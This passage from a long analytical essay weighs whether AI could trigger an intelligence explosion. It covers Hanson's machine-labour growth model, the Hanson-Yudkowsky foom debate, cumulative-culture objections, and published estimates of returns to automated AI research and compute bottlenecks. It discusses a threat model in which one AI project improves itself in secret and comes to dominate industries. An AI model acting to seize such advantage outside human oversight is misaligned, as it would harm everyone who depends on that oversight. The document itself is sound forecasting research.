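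The eras are also open to dispute. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doubling times of world output since the year 0 as roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, with the current one taking more than 20. On this reading, growth sped up step by step until the later twentieth century and then slowed, without separate modes. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had modelled such data in a paper said the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might add little to a verbal debate.

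Hanson points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology had much visible effect on it. If the overall rate of progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims, it would have risen almost fortyfold in that time. Either economic output misses most technical progress or the general acceleration didn't happen, and both possibilities are awkward for Kurzweil.

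### An economy in which machines do the work

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests one reason growth might have stopped speeding up. Population can't double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. That limit might disappear if machines could substitute for human labour, and Hanson expects this substitution to start the next growth mode.

Hanson argues by elimination. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small share of the economy, so even a huge advance in one of them adds little to total output. Radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which is less than a tenth of US output. By contrast, wages alone account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson calls human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our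 entire economy".

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how fast the economy would grow if machines could relieve this shortage. His production equation is

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

where *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is the stock of computers that assist workers, and *K* is all other capital. The exponents express how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

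While machine workers are too expensive to use, the economy's steady growth rate is

*g* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *h* is the growth rate of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Once machine workers are cheap enough, labour's contribution grows with the fall in computer prices and no longer with the human population:

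*g* = (*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, or a doubling every 16 years. The second gives 45%, or a doubling every 18 months.

The result depends on the assumptions. If a fifth of labour's contribution still has to come from humans, the doubling time is 27 months. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, moving just 4% of labour's contribution to machines, which lowers the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.24, is enough to make growth accelerate continually instead of holding steady.

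Hanson's model bears on the stall claim because nearly all of its 45% growth comes from falling computer prices. Setting *p* to zero in the second formula gives growth of 4.3%, the same as before machines did any of the work. In the basic model, then, machine workers produce rapid growth only while they keep getting cheaper. A halt in chipmaking would end that growth unless better software made machine workers cheaper just as quickly.

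Hanson's projection of historical trends gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years, though with large uncertainties. That date has passed, and the economy still grows by only about 3% a year. This counts against his timing more than against the model, since machines do not yet do most jobs.

Hanson's forecast doesn't require machines to become more intelligent than people; he says machines that can do most important mental tasks as well as humans seem sufficient. His account therefore competes with the view that ever smarter designers drive the explosion. But adding very large numbers of new minds is also a cognitive advance, and Hanson himself argues that cheaper materials, energy or transport couldn't produce the same effect. He and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether minds are the critical input than about whether their growth would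 happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

### Tools that improve tools

A central question in Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog debate of late 2008 was whether an intelligence explosion depends on advances in intelligence or on technology in general. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very suddenly.

Hanson began with the tools people use to improve other tools. These can form loops, in which A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. When a loop is short and each tool greatly helps to improve the next, all of them can improve quickly. But these bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

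Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool. It has found tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. If it would take a great deal, he wanted to know why the same story should be more believable when the tool is an AI.

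Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built a working system, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long lead in the most powerful technology of the century, and it was deliberately using its tools to build better ones. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

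Yudkowsky replied that competitors differ in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse, for example, lets a programmer edit text faster but doesn't change the programmer's reasoning. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

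Engelbart's failure is good evidence that assisting researchers isn't enough for a takeover. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that replace researchers, since none of his tools could do that. But Hanson's point about small insights still applies to them. A closed AI project will fall behind the rest of the world, however clever its AI is, if most improvements come from people using a product in many different places. But if most come from thought and experiment, a project with a million AI researchers could make thousands of small discoveries without outside help.

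Hanson also wrote that one competitor's lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller when firms need one another's products or can copy one another's ideas. He thought farming and industry spread more evenly than the earliest life did mainly because information leaked. So even if an explosion started inside one laboratory, it might not stay there for long.

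### Society as the thing that improves

A third argument starts from cumulative culture, the process by which people inherit techniques, improve them a little and pass them on. Yudkowsky noted that people got from farming to computers with essentially the same brain. On the cultural view, the progress therefore came from improvements in society's knowledge and tools. A better brain, or an AI, would be one more part of the system that produces these improvements, and the rest of the system would still limit how fast they came.

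Vinding makes this argument about AI in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He says people came to dominate through a combination of hands, upright walking, speech and a brain that can acquire culture, so intelligence isn't their only advantage over lions. A clever head without arms or legs couldn't escape from a lion. He regards cognitive abilities as tools too, with no special ingredient called intelligence behind them. He argues that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy, and that only advancing the entire economy would overcome these shortages.

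He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself, because its new chips help it design the next ones. Yet Intel's growth had slowed in percentage terms, as had Google's. Naam concluded that negative feedback often limits positive feedback.

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet suggested one possible source of this negative feedback. He thinks science makes only linear progress even though its resources grow exponentially, because the people who enter a field first make the easy and important discoveries. To illustrate this, he simulated a field with a limited number of possible discoveries of random importance and difficulty. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each chose the most valuable discoveries they could make with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher's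 discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

Chollet then supposed that an AI speeds up with each discovery, but that each discovery is less valuable than the last by a constant factor. The total value of all its discoveries is then finite, so its speed levels off while its discoveries keep losing value, and progress falls towards zero. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption of a constant factor. The simulation hardly supports that assumption, because the value falls by 61% from the first researcher to the second but by only 21% from the second to the third. Chollet had no data for the model and told readers to treat it as something from a random blog. He also accepted that progress could be exponential at first if many big discoveries remained, which might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

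One reply to this case is that an input can limit growth even while it stays fixed. Suppose that research output is the square root of the product of brainpower and tools. If tools improve a hundredfold and brainpower doesn't change, output rises tenfold. Better tools account for all of that rise, yet output would have risen a hundredfold if brainpower had also risen a hundredfold. So the history of progress with unchanged brains shows that progress didn't require better brains, but it doesn't show that better brains would add little.

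Some evidence suggests that thinking is scarce. In Hanson's model, wages rise with output per person as long as only humans can do the work, and he notes that this matches experience so far. Total brainpower has also grown. The 4 million foragers in his estimates have become more than 8 billion people, partly because better farming could feed them. If more minds count as a cognitive advance, the past acceleration was partly cognitive.

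The same equation also supports Vinding. If brainpower rises a hundredfold and tools stay fixed, output again rises only tenfold. The reply shows that more thinking would be valuable, but not that it would be enough on its own.

Lukas Gloor suggested in conversation that humans are above the threshold of intelligence needed to get the full benefit of culture, that chimpanzees are below it, and that there might be a similar threshold for self-improvement. Vinding objects that people benefit from culture to very different degrees and that their abilities lie along many dimensions. He is probably right that no single number captures these abilities, but a threshold could depend on a combination of them. An AI trained on human writing also starts with access to much of human culture, so its builders don't have to wait for it to accumulate its own.

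### What each view predicts

| View | Where acceleration starts | How widely it spreads at first | Whether a halt in other fields would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater intelligence | In AI research, or wherever people first improve minds | Possibly no further than one project | Not necessarily, if better software is enough |
| Kurzweil's law | In many technologies at once, and long before AI reaches the human level | Across all technology, or at least all information technology | Yes, if it came before superhuman minds; after that, they might get round it |
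| Hanson's economics | In the labour market, once machines can do most jobs cheaply | Across the economy, through trade and copied ideas | Yes, if machine workers stopped getting cheaper |
| Cumulative culture | In society's whole stock of tools and knowledge | Only as fast as hardware, energy and other fields improve | Yes, and fairly soon |

The arrival of very capable AI can't settle the question, because it is compatible with every row of the table. Rapid progress in AI can't settle it either if chips are also getting better and companies are spending more on them. Faster progress in AI research with no comparable change in medicine, energy or manufacturing would be evidence against Kurzweil's broad law. It would be weaker evidence against Hanson's view, because he doesn't expect the whole economy to speed up until machines can do most jobs. The most informative test would be to hold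 the hardware fixed and see whether AI systems can still speed up AI research.

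## Whether AI could keep improving itself on unchanged hardware

Nobody has tested what happens when AI systems do all of a laboratory's research on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers instead predict the outcome by combining a growth model from economics with data on how fast AI software has improved so far.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI systems might not need better chips to keep improving, because better software could make them dramatically more capable on existing ones. They were replying to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who often ask whether AI systems could build better chips fast enough. If Eth and Davidson are right, an intelligence explosion could happen even if other technology stalled and the world's stock of computers stopped growing.

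### The growth condition

Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when that compute halves. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

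Most work on this question borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ *A*^(1−β)

where *R* is research effort. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

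1. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *R*^λ *A*^(−β).
2. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, because β is above zero.
3. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*.
4. Replacing *R* with *A* turns the growth rate into *A*^(λ−β), again leaving out a constant. It rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, which means that *r* = λ/β must be above 1.

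The returns to research effort, *r*, is the ratio of doublings in algorithmic efficiency to doublings in cumulative research effort. At *r* = 1.5, doubling cumulative research effort would make algorithms about 2.8 times as efficient.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table takes λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
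|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand in every row. At *r* = 0.7, AI systems keep improving themselves, but the improvements come so slowly that progress fades.

At *r* = 1.5 the doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months, and so on, and infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, physical limits would stop the series well before the end, since the fortieth doubling would take about half an hour and bring the total gain to a trillionfold.

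Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a less obvious objection. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems have to build and deploy an improvement before they can use it to make the next one. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for one trip around this loop shrinks towards zero. If every trip takes at least a month, there is no such date. Growth can still be faster than exponential, however, because each trip can multiply capability by more than the last one did. A minimum time per trip therefore rules out the infinite limit without ruling out an intelligence explosion. (Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β. His *r* and the one used here always cross 1 together, but they otherwise differ.)

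### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence against endless acceleration is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chan and colleagues report that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

This shows that β is above zero, but not whether *r* is above 1. In a field where *r* is 1.5 and λ is 1, β is two-thirds. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take 1.59 times as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, the tenth would take 32 years. To keep a steady pace, the field would have to expand its workforce by 59% for every doubling. An economist studying it would conclude that ideas were getting much harder to find. Yet progress in the same field would accelerate if AI systems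 did the research and became more numerous with each improvement.

A better strain of wheat, like the printing press, can't replace researchers, so farming lacks this feedback. AI software lacked it too until recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies suggesting that progress in AI algorithms would also slow if AI systems didn't help with the research.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. On unchanged hardware, only the labour can grow, so the relevant *r* is lower than an estimate based on total spending.

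### How fast algorithms have been improving

Estimating *r* requires a figure for how fast efficiency rises, and published estimates disagree. Most come from Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill, Hans Gundlach, Ege Erdil and their colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Doubling time | Estimated by |
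|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| The whole process of making a model | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 |
| The whole process of making a model | 10 times | 3.6 months | Ho, 2026 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 7.1 months | Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 |
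| Image recognition | 2.5 times | 9 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 |
| Training, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09 times | 8 years | Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 |

The last row is so low because many improvements help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 depended on scale. That leaves only a factor of about 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at any size.

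If compute had not increased since 2012, most of the 6,930-fold gain would not have appeared. But researchers might have looked for different improvements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute.

The price of running a language model at a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but this overstates what better algorithms would achieve on unchanged hardware. The fall also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and the practice of spending more on training so that the finished model costs less to run.

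### Estimates of *r*

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both were fairly steady. If efficiency triples every year and effort triples too, *r* is 1. If effort only doubles, *r* is about 1.6.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli combines several of the estimates above into a rate of algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing this by the growth of staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year, gives an *r* of 1.07. With the same rate of progress, *r* would be above 4 if effort meant research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number has grown by only about 23% a year, and about 0.8 if effort included the fast-growing compute that laboratories spend on experiments.

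Published estimates vary almost as widely. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled in different fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Davidson returned to the subject with Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues rely on, measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess.

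| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's interval for another subfield of AI is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Their central estimates for all three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because the two papers Davidson co-wrote both draw heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

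Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's paper, presents it as evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. "Could" is appropriate because, although most central estimates of *r* are above 1, most of the ranges extend below it. Even the figure for language models comes from a period when compute was growing quickly, so researchers may credit software with progress that came from hardware. As Chan and colleagues note, this would make *r* look higher than it would be on fixed chips.

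Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only the initial training of a model and miss improvements in later training or in the software that lets a model use tools. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year. The equations may not hold when millions of AI researchers arrive at once.

Even if *r* were known exactly, the speed of an explosion would be uncertain. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months.

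A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume λ is at most 1, since researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

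Both figures leave out any sudden jump when AI systems first replace human researchers. Davidson and Houlden include that jump and also consider how much further software can improve. They guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

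### What better AI adds to research now

The basic model assumes that research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. This is reasonable if AI systems do all the research, but at present people do some of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time.

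Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

- The returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, so *r* is 1.
- The rise in research effort for each extra point on the index, which is the unknown.
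- The rise in the index when algorithms improve. Multiplying training compute by 2.72 goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that the same improvement in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The unknown must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, so each point on the index has to raise AI research productivity by at least about 15%. (With compounding, the threshold is closer to 17%, but the data are too rough for the difference to matter.)

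For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI made software engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

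Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers people's own work, while research depends on compute as well as labour. The true return over that period was therefore probably below 9%. But 9% is an average, and the latest points have probably added more than the earliest. Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

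The conclusion also depends on *r* being 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a 9% return would just exceed it. Combining these figures isn't strictly valid, because Ho and Whitfill count authors, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count compute. Still, a change in *r* well within the published range can reverse the result.

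The calibration describes research in which people still do much of the work, so it doesn't contradict the claim that progress would accelerate after full automation, when every efficiency gain would proportionally increase the number of AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that acceleration could be real but brief. If AI can improve only a process that uses half of the training compute, for example, the total gain can't exceed twofold, just as with a half-automated project. Some algorithms also have a ceiling, so code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. A laboratory might therefore see what looks like the start of an explosion, only for it to end once AI has made the improvements it is good at.

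AI might also improve mainly at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the results quickly, while improving slowly at most other useful work. Such a system could keep improving itself on unchanged hardware for a long time without becoming a superintelligence.

### Whether cheaper minds can stand in for better ones

The equation behind *r* assumes that researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, reducing the compute an AI needs, so that more copies can run on the same chips, can't fully replace making it more capable.

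His model divides research into many tasks. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is its output per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another.

If only AI's efficiency improves, people remain the limit on the tasks AI can't do. Using Tadepalli's preferred figure for how easily one task can substitute for another, automating half the tasks lets a laboratory do at most about six times as much research as its human staff could do alone, and automating 90% raises that maximum to about 370 times. Running more copies of the same AI can bring the laboratory closer to these limits but can't raise them.

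If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers, and chips that can do the work of another 1,000, can never do the work of more than 2,000 researchers. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so a workforce that has stopped growing eventually makes slower progress.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires a separate condition for each kind of improvement:

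- The growth rate of efficiency, divided by the growth rate of research effort, must be above 1. This is the familiar *r*, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it.
- The rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks must also be high enough compared with the growth of research effort. The more easily tasks can replace one another, the lower this requirement is.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

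Tadepalli's central estimates satisfy both conditions. The efficiency ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%, but both held in only 49%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover noisy historical data.

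The 60% figure is less reliable than it looks, because only 15 of the tasks it is based on took people more than four hours. But the capability ratio is well above the threshold, and would have stayed above it, at about 1.4, if Tadepalli had fitted all the tasks longer than one hour.

A small error in the estimate of efficiency growth could change the result. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the cost of running open models, which alone would give a ratio of 1.36. Counting only improvements that don't depend on scale would give a ratio of about 0.1. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

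A ratio just above 1 might also make little practical difference. With an efficiency ratio of 1.07 and λ = 1, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the one before once efficiency is the limiting factor. Progress would become ten times as fast only after about 51 doublings, a gain of more than a quadrillionfold. At *r* = 1.5, the same speedup would take about ten doublings. Someone could accept that the condition for acceleration is met and still doubt that software alone would compress years of progress into months.

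Tadepalli's model probably understates the value of greater intelligence, because it treats doing any single task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply. An AI far better than any person at choosing which experiments to run would therefore count only as a more efficient worker. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability would speed up research more than the usual equations imply.

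Ord says that models based on efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Most existing estimates of *r* are therefore more informative about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run than about how good those researchers could become.

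## Whether computing power, data or time would halt the process

To test an idea for a better algorithm, an AI researcher usually has to train a model, which takes chips. If better software lets a laboratory run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, each has at most a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that a researcher had before. Tadepalli left this problem out of his model, which uses compute only to run the AI researchers. His result that 49% of simulations produced an explosion therefore assumes that no shortage of compute for experiments or training slows the research.

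### How far researchers can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing laboratory increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits what the laboratory can do, however much it has of the other.

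The usual formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

*R* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *R* is research effort, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour and σ is the elasticity. This example sets *R*, *K* and *L* to 1 today and keeps *K* at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to *R* = 2/(1 + 1/*L*), so a thousandfold rise in labour only doubles research effort. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and *R* = (½ + ½√*L*)², so the same rise in labour increases research effort about 266 times.

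| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, enough to fit a year of progress into 12 days. But ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed at its ceiling, so the pace would soon drop.

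The thirtyfold ceiling also depends on the equal weights. If laboratories spend their research money sensibly, the weight on compute should match its share of the research budget. In an essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that this share is between 59% and 75%. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the ceiling falls to about eightfold.

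If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but *r* must be multiplied by labour's share before it is compared with 1. If that share is a third, the central estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63. Ho and Whitfill note that this correction puts all their estimates below 1. So most of the published evidence for acceleration on fixed hardware depends on researchers being able to replace compute fairly easily.

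### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what leading laboratories bought. They covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, although the years they list make 25. For each observation, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

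In the baseline version, researchers need raw compute. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which would make them good substitutes.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. It therefore divides research compute by the compute used in a frontier training run, which gives the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

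The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive. Over the same period, wages made up a shrinking share of laboratories' budgets. If compute is the input, laboratories were shifting money towards something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if it could replace labour. If the input is experiments, they were spending a growing share on something even as its price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

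Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but nobody knows whether the ratio was constant.

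The baseline result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell to 0.89. A value below 1 would put a ceiling on research effort, although they describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results.

They show that with an elasticity below 1, acceleration on fixed hardware can continue only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI's help, which they consider fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether experiments do need more.

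If a laboratory only wants to match today's level of capability, better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs for experiments, and each doubling of efficiency halves the amount needed for a full-size test. But a laboratory that always aims to improve the best model it can train will use the new efficiency to train a better model on the same chips, so a full-size test of the next idea will take as many chips as before.

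### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers can avoid full-size tests if small ones predict what will happen at full size. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments in place of one. More careful researchers might also choose better experiments and discard bad ideas before testing them. This is the best reply to the objection that limited computing power would halt the process, and it shows specifically how greater intelligence could help.

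Whitfill and Wu point out, however, that a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of experiments only once. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as their numbers grew.

Chan and colleagues give two examples of extrapolation from very small training runs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves relating a language model's performance to its size, data and compute, and advised laboratories to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise and found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

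Kaplan's mistake is evidence for both sides. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's group tested and diverge at larger ones. A laboratory that relied on the small runs would have wasted compute on its biggest models. But later researchers traced the error partly to an incomplete count of the models' parameters and to a warm-up period that was the same length for every model. Better researchers could have avoided both problems without more chips.

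Gundlach and colleagues used small runs to show that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM is an older one. In models of only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the scale of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times, above other researchers' estimates of 20 to 50 times.

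But they already knew which design had turned out best. An automated laboratory would have to find the best design among thousands of candidates, most of which would fail and some of which might look bad at small scale but good at large scale. Nobody has shown that small experiments are reliable enough for that.

### How much past progress depended on growing scale

Estimates of *r* may be too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware, by an amount that depends on how many past software gains needed larger scale.

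In small transformers, most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold improvement. The gains also overlapped, so combining the changes, including the move from the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other innovations from the literature, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

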